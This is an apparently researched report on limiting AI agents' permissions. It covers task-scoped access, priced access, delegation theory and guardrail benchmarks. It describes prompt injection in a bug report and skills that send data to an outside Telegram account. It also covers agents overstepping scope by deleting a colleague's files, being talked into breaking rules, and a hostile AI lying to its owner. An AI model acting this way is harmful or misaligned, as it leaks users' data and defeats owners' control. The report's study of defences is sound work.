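A firm that restricts its agents may fall behind one that doesn't. Engineer's Codex lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have finished or begun large rewrites, and reports that six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. It urges firms to go back to the small improvements they had always put off, since an engineer may now be able to finish 10 or 20 of them in a week. A firm that takes this advice while its competitor is still approving each command could gain a substantial lead.

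But the successful competitors are the ones everybody hears about. Take 100 firms like the invented one, each running an unrestricted agent at the original odds of 1 in 10,000. About 30 of them will get through a year without a disaster and save $120,000 each, while the other 70 will each lose at least $200,000. A firm with the ban expects to keep about $107,000, so it will see 30 rivals ahead of it and may conclude that its caution was a mistake.

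If the true chance is instead one in a million, nearly 99 of the 100 firms get through the year, and the ban is a handicap. So the competition argument depends on the same unknown probability as the case for bans. It also assumes that the faster firm is faster because it has fewer limits, but it may just have better tests.

### Which parts can be tested

False denials are the easiest part to measure. A firm can log every request that a limit blocks and ask someone who did not write the rule whether the task needed it. Researchers have begun to publish such counts. To measure upkeep, a firm only has to record the hours people spend on limits each time they add a tool or a task. A firm could also run the same work with and without a particular ban in a small trial. Sumner tried out his process on three files before running it on all 1,448, and a trial of that size could be used here.

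The competition argument is much harder to test because firms that loosen the limits on their agents also tend to differ from other firms in money, staff and the quality of their checks.

People don't record the tasks they decide not to delegate. A firm could randomly give some teams an agent with known prohibitions and other teams the same agent without them, then count the tasks each team delegates and the tasks the agent abandons. If Koby is right, the teams with prohibitions will delegate more work, while his critics should expect those teams to get less done.

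## The case for setting permissions task by task

The shop's $50 refund cap holds up the $80 claim, yet it would let the agent pay $49 for a broken $12 saucer. Supporters of a third view think the problem is using one limit for every task. They want software to work out what access each task needs, grant only that and withdraw it when the task ends.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a payment to explain the problem. OAuth is the usual way websites let other software act for a user. When someone asks an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and a yes covers any amount to anyone. A $500 cap narrows this but still allows a $499 transfer when the user agreed to $100. Finer permissions can't cover every case either, because the right amount may depend on something the agent has yet to look up, as when a user asks it to send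 a quarter of their bank balance.

In their design, each server uses the user's request to determine exactly which call it should receive, and refers any other call to the user. They compare the agent to an escrow company in a house purchase, which pays the inspector and the seller as the contract requires and then has no further access to the buyer's money. In their tests, the system allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. But they assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user reviewed it carefully.

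Withdrawing access matters as much as granting it narrowly. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs one more file partway through a job. A fixed list of permitted files would leave that file accessible until the job ended. The paper's software grants access for the step that needs the file, then withdraws it.

### Why employees get access by role

Firms usually give employees broader access than any single task requires. A bookkeeper gets access to the accounts on her first day and keeps it until she leaves, because otherwise somebody would have to consider a request for every invoice. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that firms no longer need this compromise for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions in well under a second. Noyan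 writes that an agent is "more governable than a human employee" in this one respect.

To test the idea, Noyan used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task's label lists the fewest permissions it needs, out of 15 that include reading a database, sending email outside the company and making web requests. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the originals. Noyan used 500 of the tasks to train a classifier, a small language model that reads a task and predicts the permissions it needs, and the other 100 to test it.

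The classifier was one of three layers. The other two were role limits, which gave each department a fixed list of permissions, and fixed prohibitions, which removed one permission from pairs that are dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read a customer database and make web requests could send the data to a stranger.

The main measure is risk-weighted access. Each permission counts for 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, and an agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. Role limits reduced this to an average of 22.35 points per task, 27.9% below full access. Adding the classifier reduced it to 4.85 points, or 84.4% below full access. Only about half a point of the remaining access was not needed for the task.

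That measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a classifier that granted nothing would score 100%. It has to be read alongside the share of tasks that lost at least one permission they needed.

| What sets the access | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
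| The same, with fixed prohibitions | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, with no departments exempt from the prohibitions | 85.0% | 28% |

Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks denied a permission they needed, and a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the types of permission. No version met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the classifier's true rate of false denials could be from about 14% to 30%, and even 14% is too high. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied needed permissions less often than the classifier, on 11% of tasks, but granted unnecessary ones more often, on 42%.

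For the hypothetical firm with 1,000 tasks a month, a 21% false-denial rate means about 210 tasks would fail or stop to ask somebody for more access. That is far fewer interruptions than checking every task, but about twice as many blocked tasks as the 10% assumed for the firm's ban. When Noyan used a fixed allow-list instead of the classifier to decide on external email, false denials fell from 21% to 18% and precision rose.

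### What happened to the fixed prohibitions

The prohibitions added no measurable benefit because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then measured their effect if an attacker got past the classifier and only the role limits remained. In that case, the prohibitions removed 11.5% of the risk-weighted access in Engineering and in Security, and 13.6% in Data and Analytics. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. The other three departments had no forbidden pair on their lists, so nothing changed there.

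Nearly all of this blocked work was avoidable, because 56 of the 57 affected tasks did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. For instance, every department's list included reading uploaded files, so the rule against combining that with web requests took web access away from analysts' agents that had no uploaded file to read. Noyan suggests that software block one permission in the pair only after an agent has used the other. This should avoid almost all of the false denials, but it has not been tested.

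These results are a weak argument against prohibitions in general. None of the 600 tasks was an attack, and the rules exist for attacks and for failures of the classifier. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much if somebody tampers with the description of a task. The rules also apply to pairs of permissions, so Koby's bans on single irreversible actions, such as putting code on the live system, would not go wrong in the same way.

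### Removing an action or attaching a condition

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compare blunt and task-based limits in *SkillScope*. They studied "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent a new ability. Of 68,312 public skills, they found 6,590 that did something the user's task did not authorise or did not need. One skill tracks periods of concentrated work. A user who asks for a graph of the past week gets one, but the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer's network settings and command history.

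Deleting an offending action from a skill also removes it for other users who may want it. For example, a skill that summarises changes to a codebase might also send its report to an outside address. This is a leak if the user wanted a local summary, but it is the intended result if the user asked to share the report. SkillScope keeps the action and adds a condition, so that the agent should perform it only when the current request calls for it.

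Wu and colleagues tested both remedies on 249 legitimate tasks. Agents completed all 249 with the conditions, but 144 (58%) with the actions removed outright. The conditions also cut the number of unauthorised or unnecessary actions from 472 to 54, counting each action at most once per task.

This supports the claim that much of the usefulness lost to a limit is lost because the limit is coarse, though the comparison favors SkillScope. Outright removal deleted every action that had been excessive in at least one task, whereas an owner who writes bans picks out a few disasters. SkillScope also seems to have derived its conditions from the same 249 tasks, so it may do worse on new requests. Many of the conditions are written instructions that the agent's own model has to interpret, and some of the 54 remaining actions happened because the agent overlooked the condition among the surrounding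 text.

### What a request leaves out

Setting permissions by task works only if the task description contains enough information, and people often leave out necessary details. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 software-maintenance tasks to three coding agents, including Claude Code in its auto mode. In each product, a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions for the user. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the separate model approves the action.

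The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A stronger model can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. When the researchers used a stronger model as the checker for OpenAI's Codex, it approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model.

Stating the scope of each task greatly reduced errors. The researchers added a sentence to each request, such as one saying that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one component. On the same recorded actions, wrongful approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and false denials fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended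 correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

So a clearer limit led to more finished work, at least on a benchmark that deliberately leaves the scope vague. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key. A business owner has to know the rule and write it down herself, and an owner who can do that has already done much of what Koby asks.

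Some tasks have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that this is true of about 30% to 33% of tasks on the permission tables Microsoft publishes for its Graph service, and 3.2% on Google's tables. The sets always authorise different operations, so somebody has to choose between them. The shop's agent might confirm a delivery by reading the courier's account or by searching the inbox for the courier's messages, and the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which the owner should prefer.

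The shop faces a further difficulty because strangers write most of its tasks. Surapani and colleagues warn that someone can manipulate a prompt to request broader permissions than the user intended. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that a user's request and text found in a document should not carry equal weight in deciding what an agent may access. In their design, a model proposes short-lived permissions and a fixed program checks them before they take effect. In the shop, a customer's email could determine which order the agent looks up, but only the owner's policy could determine how much it pays.

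### Access at a rising price

If a classifier will sometimes guess wrongly at the start of a task, one answer is to let the agent request more access as it works. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose this in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, under the name "elastic least privilege". The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more for a limited time, at a price and within bounds that its owner has set. It may never hold certain combinations of permissions, whatever the price.

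Borrowed permissions use up the agent's budget by the minute, and the budget refills slowly. In the paper's example, read access to a resource has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. To set the rate, the software adds up the weights of everything borrowed and multiplies the total by a factor that grows as the agent approaches a limit. Under one such limit, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way of sending or changing things outside. The factor is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination already present. It is 1.5 for one of the three elements and 3 for two, and the software refuses the third. Repeated requests raise the rate further.

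A coding agent that has read public bug reports already has one element, the untrusted input, so read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public project adds a second element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes to find a fault, then borrows write access for six more when the combined rate is slightly higher, at 14 units a minute, and then gives up both permissions, it uses 9 + 84 = 93 units. Holding both from the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 units.

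Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a bug report contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private project a minute. Each loan uses more of its budget than the last, and after eight it has too little left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for access to 22 private projects, though the agent's task was only to summarise bug reports. The ceiling blocks publication throughout, even after the borrowed access has lapsed, because the agent has already read the private code.

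The authors chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested the whole system. They concede that the budget limits how much an agent can reach and for how long, but not how much harm it does, since a secret can leak in seconds. They would therefore put access under the ceiling, or require approval for each use, if nobody could undo its misuse. This is close to Koby's list of bans. The ceiling also produces false denials, for example when a user really does want to move private code into a public project.

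The idea of pricing access dates back to at least 2004, when a JASON report proposed that intelligence staff spend tokens to open secret documents. Later researchers worried that budgeting these tokens would burden people. An AI agent can compare prices at every step without tiring, but it has no natural reason to save tokens.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested whether agents choose differently when each tool is labelled with its level of privilege and a cost. They ran eight models through 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could all do the job, three of them needlessly powerful. The labels made models less likely to try a powerful tool before the ordinary ones, by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. However, the models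 often just used the powerful tool later. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privilege worked best, raising the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Because almost half the tasks still fell short of that standard, the researchers recommend labels as a supplement to enforced limits.

Training can help too, but it may not carry over to new settings. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the access a task required. On their own test tasks, the share of runs that finished safely rose from 64% to 98%. But on the 544 scenarios, with no special instruction, the trained model overreached 45.0% of the time and the untrained one 45.2%.

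### Precision and predictability

The main objection to all these schemes is that an owner may not be able to know a limit that changes with every task. Koby's argument works only if she can say in advance what the agent cannot do. If software sets the access for each complaint, her answer depends on what the next customer writes. If the classifier runs on another company's model, the answer may also change when the supplier updates it, as Noyan points out. She can read the log on Friday to see what access the agent had, but by then she has already decided whether to check its work.

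In Noyan's figures, the role limits, which an owner could write on a card, removed 27.9% of risk-weighted access. A classifier removed another 56.5 percentage points, but the owner would learn its decisions one task at a time. A shop with one bank account has more reason to care about the classifier's single worst decision than a large firm does, since the firm might be content to know the error rate and budget for it.

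The objection is much weaker when the owner writes the task herself. If she writes "Send Bob $100", she knows the limit exactly, and she knows more about what the agent may do than she would with a standing $500 cap. The objection matters most for work like the shop's, where customers start the tasks.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) offers a reply for those cases. Its scheme fixes a ceiling *B* when the owner first grants access, and only the owner can replace it. The software proposes access for the current moment, but the agent receives only the part that lies within *B*. Access can shrink freely but can grow only with evidence to justify it, such as passed tests, and good performance never moves the ceiling. The proof is that an action has no effects beyond those it requested, the software admits only requests within current access, and current access lies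 within *B*, so every effect lies within *B*. The grant also lapses if the agent changes in a way the owner did not accept beforehand, for example by switching to a new model.

The proof assumes that every action passes through the controlling software, that actions do no more than their requests state, and that the agent can't alter the software. It doesn't show that the owner would have wanted an action, since a refund under the ceiling can still go to the wrong customer.

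In the shop, the owner could keep her $300 daily total as the ceiling and replace the $50 cap on single refunds with the price of the item in the complaint. The agent could then refund the customer with the $80 claim at midnight, and it would refund at most $12 for the saucer. This task-level limit makes the agent more useful and small overpayments rarer, and the owner can still sleep knowing that she can't lose more than $300 in a day.

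This works less well as legitimate tasks become more varied, because the ceiling has to allow the largest of them. If the shop also sells $450 dinner services, a $300 ceiling blocks some refunds that the shop owes. Raising the ceiling to $500 would allow those refunds, but she could then lose up to $500 on any day, however tightly the software limits refunds for ordinary complaints. If she could bear to lose $300 but not $500, she would do better to keep the $300 ceiling and approve the occasional dinner service refund herself.

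## How tight a limit can be before it costs more than it saves

The shop owner choosing between a $300 and a $500 ceiling faces a trade-off that economists have analysed since the 1970s. A few simple assumptions are enough to work out how low a ceiling can go before it does more harm than good.

### Choosing what to allow

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977, which he developed in a 1984 paper. In the theory, the agent sees facts that the owner can't, and its goals differ slightly from hers. She can't tie its pay to its decisions, so she can influence them only by limiting the actions it may choose from. The assumption about pay suits an AI agent, but it fits employees less well because they often earn bonuses.

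The permitted set could be a range, a list, or a range with a hole in it. Holmström proved that an unbroken range is best in the standard example below. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that in a wider class of cases a range remains best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the owner's. *Relational delegation* (2007), by the same economists, finds that a simple threshold is best for any smooth distribution of the facts when the agent's bias is small. An owner therefore has little need for complicated rules when the agent's preferences differ only slightly from the owner's.

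### The best cap

The standard example uses the same preferences as He and colleagues' model. If the right action is *t* and the agent takes *a*, the owner loses (*a* − *t*)², while the agent prefers *t* + *b*, where *b* is a fixed bias. But the owner now knows that *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants to minimize her average loss instead of her worst-case loss.

Without a limit, the agent always takes *t* + *b* and she loses *b*². If she decides alone, without seeing *t*, her best choice is 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

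Now suppose she forbids anything above a cap *c*, which is at least *b*. When *t* is below *c* − *b*, the cap makes no difference, and she loses *b*². This happens with probability *c* − *b*. When *t* is higher, the agent takes *c*, and she loses (*c* − *t*)². Integrating that loss from *t* = *c* − *b* to *t* = 1 gives ((1 − *c*)³ + *b*³)/3, so her expected loss is

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + ((1 − *c*)³ + *b*³)/3.

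As the cap *c* rises, the owner's loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², where *b* is the agent's bias. The rate is zero at the best cap, *c* = 1 − *b*, which saves 4*b*³/3 compared with having no cap. This is a fraction 4*b*/3 of the unrestricted loss, so even the best cap saves only a small share of the loss when the agent's bias is small.

A cap is worse than none when *c* is below 1 − 2*b*, because *L*(*c*) is then greater than the unrestricted loss *b*². The difference, *L*(*c*) − *b*², factorises as (1 − *c* − 2*b*)(1 − *c* + *b*)²/3, which is positive when *c* is below 1 − 2*b*. This holds for *b* up to 1/3, because the formula needs *c* to be at least *b*. Once *b* reaches 1/2, even the best cap leaves the owner no better off than deciding alone.

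### The cap in the shop

Suppose the fair refund for a complaint is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and without a limit, the agent would always pay $20 too much, so *b* is 0.2. The last column of the table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Limit | Expected loss | Typical error per refund |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.040 | $20.00 |
| $100 cap | 0.035 | $18.62 |
| $80 cap (the best) | 0.029 | $17.13 |
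| $60 cap | 0.040 | $20.00 |
| $50 cap | 0.056 | $23.73 |
| No agent: $50 to everyone | 0.083 | $28.87 |

The $50 cap prevents some overpayments, but under it every customer who deserves more than $30 gets $50, including those who deserve $100. With a cap below about $40, the owner would do better sending everyone $50 without reading the complaints. Setting the cap $20 too low costs twice as much as setting it $20 too high, so an owner who is unsure is better off choosing the higher figure.

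These results hold only if the agent must settle every claim within the cap. If larger claims go to the owner, as they do in the crockery shop, the cap takes up her time, and customers wait longer but still get the right amount. The break-even point then depends on what her time and the customers' wait are worth.

Few owners know their agent's bias, but Ball and Gao give a general condition for the best cap that suggests how to check one without knowing the bias. With squared losses, the best cap equals the average right action among the cases the cap affects. The owner can therefore sample refunds that the agent paid at exactly the cap, work out what each customer deserved, and average the amounts. Under the $50 cap, those customers deserved between $30 and $100, or $65 on average, so the cap is too low.

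Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, which not every owner will want. If she cares only about the average error in dollars, the best cap is still $80, but the break-even cap falls from $60 to about $52. A $50 cap is still slightly worse than no cap.

A list of permitted refunds can work better than a cap when only a few amounts are ever right. Suppose every customer with a $100 item is owed $0, $50 or $100, and the owner permits only those refunds. An agent biased toward paying $20 too much would otherwise choose $20, $70 or $120. The nearest permitted amounts are $0, $50 and $100, so it pays the right refund every time.

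### Asking for advice and keeping the last word

The owner could also ask the agent what each customer deserves and set the refund herself. But she knows that a biased agent has a reason to exaggerate. Dessein (2000) compares this kind of communication with delegation and finds that an owner may give up control to make better use of what the agent knows.

With the $20 bias, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the fair refund is above or below $10. If she believes that report, she pays the average fair refund for that group, which is $5 or $55. An agent that sees a fair refund of exactly $10 would like to pay $30, halfway between those two payments, so it has no reason to misreport whether the refund is above or below $10. It would misreport if she relied on anything more detailed. Her typical error with the above-or-below report is $24.66, compared with $20 if she lets the agent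 pay whatever it likes.

The version of Dessein's paper published in 2002 adds that keeping a veto usually makes the owner worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The theory assumes that the owner can't check what the agent tells her, so it counts against approval prompts only where that is true. The shop's owner can look at the photograph of the teapot, so the result applies to her only when she approves refunds without looking.

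*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows too little to choose for herself will "rubber-stamp" a subordinate's proposal, because overruling it might make things worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

Their formulas show that the right to overrule an agent can be worth little. Suppose the agent understands 90% of complaints, the owner has time to investigate 10%, and the agent's preferred solution gives her on average 80% of the value of her own. If neither changes how hard they work, the right matters only when both are informed and they disagree. It is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.8% of the value of her best decision, before counting her time. If she investigated half the complaints, it would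 be worth 9%.

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, the main benefit of giving up formal authority is initiative, because employees have less reason to investigate when they expect their boss to overrule them. An AI agent has no career or perks to gain from getting its way, so an owner has less reason to give it the final say. However, the owner is just as short of time with an AI agent as with an employee. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the owner intervenes afterwards only if the loss is large enough to justify reversing the decision.

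They also give a reason for some prohibitions. If the agent has an easy option that it likes and that costs the owner money, such as refunding everybody in full, it may take that option and skip the investigation when given the freedom to do so. If the owner knows about the option beforehand, the best contract forbids it, and delegation then encourages effort again. Ball and Gao extend this by showing that when the agent has to work to learn the facts and its bias is at most 0.25, the best permitted set has a gap around the action the agent would choose without learning them. With the $20 bias, that action is a $70 refund, so the owner would forbid refunds close to $70 and allow larger or smaller ones. It is unclear whether this would make a language model open the photograph, since the argument depends on the agent weighing the effort against the benefit.

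### An agent whose aims are unknown

So far the owner has known which way her agent leans and by how much. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that an owner who doesn't know the size of the bias can still use a single cap for every agent if her losses grow steeply enough with the error. If the shop's agent is equally likely to be $10 or $30 too generous, the best single cap is about $78, almost the same as before. When the direction is also unknown, she may need a minimum as well, as Laussel and Long (2019) conclude for voters who don't know a future politician's preferred policy. They also find that greater uncertainty about the facts justifies a wider permitted range.

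In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that may share its owner's aims or may want to harm her as much as possible. Their example is a risky medical treatment, worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not. The owner decides which facts about patients to show the AI. She knows what share of patients need the treatment, so she would notice a report that contradicted it.

If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause at most 1% to be wrongly treated, and a helpful one can correctly identify at most 1%. As long as fewer than a third of patients need treatment, letting the AI help one more patient also lets it harm one more. Someone who simply weighs the two possibilities should therefore show the AI enough to identify every patient in need if the chance that it is hostile is below one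 half, and nothing if the chance is higher. A partial limit makes sense for someone with a fixed tolerance for harm, such as the wrongful treatment of 10% of patients.

Partial limits become more attractive when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half, because a hostile AI then has more room to lie. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and they are exactly the patients with a certain trait. The AI can report that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This matches the known total, so she treats the 60% without the trait, none of whom need it. Here the best policy is full information when the chance of a hostile AI is below one third, limited information when it is between one third and one half, and no information when it is above one half.

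The equivalent in the shop is a limit on how many complaints the agent may influence, whatever their size. The thresholds depend on the stakes. If a wrong decision did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, and few cases called for action, the owner should use the AI only if the chance that it was hostile was below 10%. The model also assumes that a hostile AI knows everything and always does its worst, so it overstates the danger from an agent that is merely unreliable.

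### One kind of job or every job

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how much misalignment an owner can accept. They consider the agent's accuracy, its alignment with her values, and its "reach", the options available to it. Handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Their theorem requires that an owner who learned exactly what the agent believes and wants would adopt its preferences in every choice. Much less alignment is needed to hand over one kind of decision, because the agent's better information can outweigh its different values.

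In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, all equally likely. She would lose $12.50 on average, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he chooses, but he weighs money differently, counting a $400 loss as only four times as bad as a $25 loss. If he decides for her, she gains about $22.90 a box on average. With Bob's information and her own values she would gain about $29.20, so his misalignment costs her roughly $6, but she still does better than she would deciding alone. The paper recommends delegation even when Alice pays Bob a $50 fee, but on these figures any fee above about $23 would leave her worse off.

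An agent's reach, meaning the options it can choose from, matters even when it has the same information and values as the person delegating to it. In another example, Alice can choose among three boxes, and Bob can choose among those three and two more that happen to be good. Alice's boxes are worth an average of $0.67 to her, while Bob's are worth an average of $1.90 to her. Permissions determine an agent's reach, so a limit that removed the two extra boxes would eliminate the whole advantage of using Bob. If one of those boxes could cost her $200,000, removing it would be the best thing she could do.

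An owner can learn from experience which jobs to hand over. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a simple learning rule moved towards the best choice, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Agents without a steady bias

The standard example assumes a constant lean in one direction, but some evidence suggests that AI agents don't behave that way. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ran 4,500 trials in which five AI models chose a worker's weekly hours from options that each came with a score. When told to act for the worker, the models always chose the highest-scoring option. When the instructions also favoured completed work for a platform, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mainly chose fewer hours, GPT-mini mainly chose more, and Qwen moved substantially in both directions.

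The experiment concerned working hours, and the researchers' instructions created the conflict, so it doesn't show how a refund agent would err. But it suggests that an owner who measures a bias in one model can't assume the next model's bias will have the same size, or even the same direction. A refund cap chosen for an agent that pays too much won't correct one that pays too little.

Random errors make a cap less useful. Suppose the shop's agent pays $20 too much half the time and $20 too little the other half. (For simplicity, this allows negative refunds.) The best cap is still $80, but it removes only 13% of the expected loss, compared with 27% for the steady bias. A cap below about $65 is worse than no cap in this case.

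The best cap is very different when errors are rare and large, like the $200,000 loss in the earlier example. Suppose the agent pays exactly the fair refund except once in 1,000 complaints, when it misreads something and sends $10,000. If losses grow with the square of the error, the best cap is about $97, just below the largest fair refund. It reduces the typical error from about $315 to less than $2, while a $50 cap would leave it at about $20. Nearly all the protection comes from having a cap at all, and tightening it further mostly blocks refunds that customers deserve.

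The $50 cap looks even worse in plain dollars. It underpays customers by an average of $12.50 a complaint, which is more than the $9.95 that the rare mistake costs with no cap. A $100 cap reduces the cost of the mistake to about five cents a complaint and doesn't block any fair refund.

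## Whether agents finish less work when rules are enforced

A rule can allow every legitimate refund and still cause an agent to complete fewer of them. When the rule blocks an action, the agent may fail to find a permitted alternative and give up on a request it could have finished. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without software enforcing the rules.

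### The same agent with and without enforcement

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Carnegie Mellon University in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They tested "symbolic guardrails", rules that ordinary code checks, without a language model, before a tool runs. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer asking. Another rule stops the agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken.

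The study used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, with 50 tasks for an airline's customer-service agent, 100 for a voice assistant in a car and 300 for an assistant that works with electronic medical records. A separate language model played the user. The agent's instructions listed all the rules in both conditions, so the study compares written rules alone with the same rules plus enforcement.

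| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs that broke a checkable rule without enforcement | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

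Success is the share of tasks the agent completed on the first attempt. The p-value is the probability of a difference in success at least as large as the one observed if enforcement had no effect.

Agents completed no fewer tasks with enforcement in any of the four comparisons, but only the car and medical gains are statistically significant. On the airline tasks, enforcement raised GPT-4o's successes from 18 to 24 and GPT-5's from 34 to 35. The p-value of 0.18 suggests that GPT-4o completed ten tasks only with enforcement and four only without it. Some of those changes are probably chance, because agents often get different results on the same task. A sample of 50 is also too small to rule out a real loss of a few points.

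Much of the medical gain may have only made up for a loss caused by a change of tools. The agent that scored 0.59 had eight specific tools instead of the benchmark's two general ones, which let the agent write its own requests to the records system. With the original two tools and no enforcement, GPT-5 succeeded on 0.64 of the tasks, and 0.67 is not significantly better than that (p = 0.27).

Enforcement also changed some of the tools. Six of the airline's 16 tools and six of the eight medical tools required extra details, such as a customer's ID, for the code to check. An agent that has to supply an ID may take more care to look it up, which could help even if the code never blocks anything. The car assistant's tools required no extra details, so its 13-point gain is the study's clearest evidence of the effect of enforcement alone.

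Across the tests, agents broke a rule that code could have checked in 20% to 78% of runs without enforcement. The highest figures come from 50 additional medical tasks in which the simulated user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule. The agent broke one in 62% of runs with the eight tools and 78% with the original two. These counts include runs in which the agent lacked the information a check required, so they may overstate how often it did something wrong. They leave out violations of rules that code cannot check, such as one about the agent's tone.

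GPT-5 broke fewer airline rules than the older GPT-4o and gained less from enforcement. If that pattern continues, the newer models that firms use in late 2026 will gain even less. Enforcement also didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents could finish, which matters more to their owners. That may well hold for newer models too, since an agent that rarely breaks a rule will rarely be refused.

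### A refusal with a reason

Hong and colleagues read records of the runs and suggest why enforcement could help. An agent that breaks a rule without noticing usually carries on and finishes the task wrongly. When code blocks the action instead, the agent gets an error message that names the rule and explains how the action broke it. The agent can then try something else, and often completes the task.

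Suppose the crockery shop's agent misreads an order number and tries to refund the wrong customer. If an enforced rule blocks the refund and returns a message that the card does not match the order, the agent has a reason to look the order up again. With only a written instruction, the agent would have sent the money and reported success.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They would have needed a third condition in which the code blocked the action without giving a reason. The explanation partly answers the critics' worry that an agent may stop trying once it knows a rule, at least where there is another way to finish the task. If the customer's original card has expired, no error message will help the agent refund it, and the agent can only pass the case to the owner.

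A firm can apply the idea with little work. Software that already blocks a refund can also return a sentence with the reason, and perhaps what the agent may do instead. Someone has to write that sentence and update it when the rule changes.

### Tasks with prohibitions in CRM-Agent-Bench

A larger benchmark, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), seems at first to suggest the opposite. It tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel, payments and customer support. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. In each task, a simulated customer makes a request and the agent changes records with its tools. The agent succeeds only if it meets every requirement.

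The scoring needs to be strict because a test that checks only the agent's reply can miss errors. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice, so the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The agent's reply to the customer was correct, and it had taken the required steps in the right order.

Of the 555 tasks, 165 include at least one prohibition. A prohibition may forbid an action or the use of certain details (such as another customer's ID), or protect a record from changes. In 2,640 trials of these tasks, the agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but met all the requirements only 66.8% of the time. On the 390 tasks without prohibitions, they succeeded 82.1% of the time. All sixteen systems did worse on the tasks with prohibitions, with gaps ranging from 8.8 to 20.0 percentage points.

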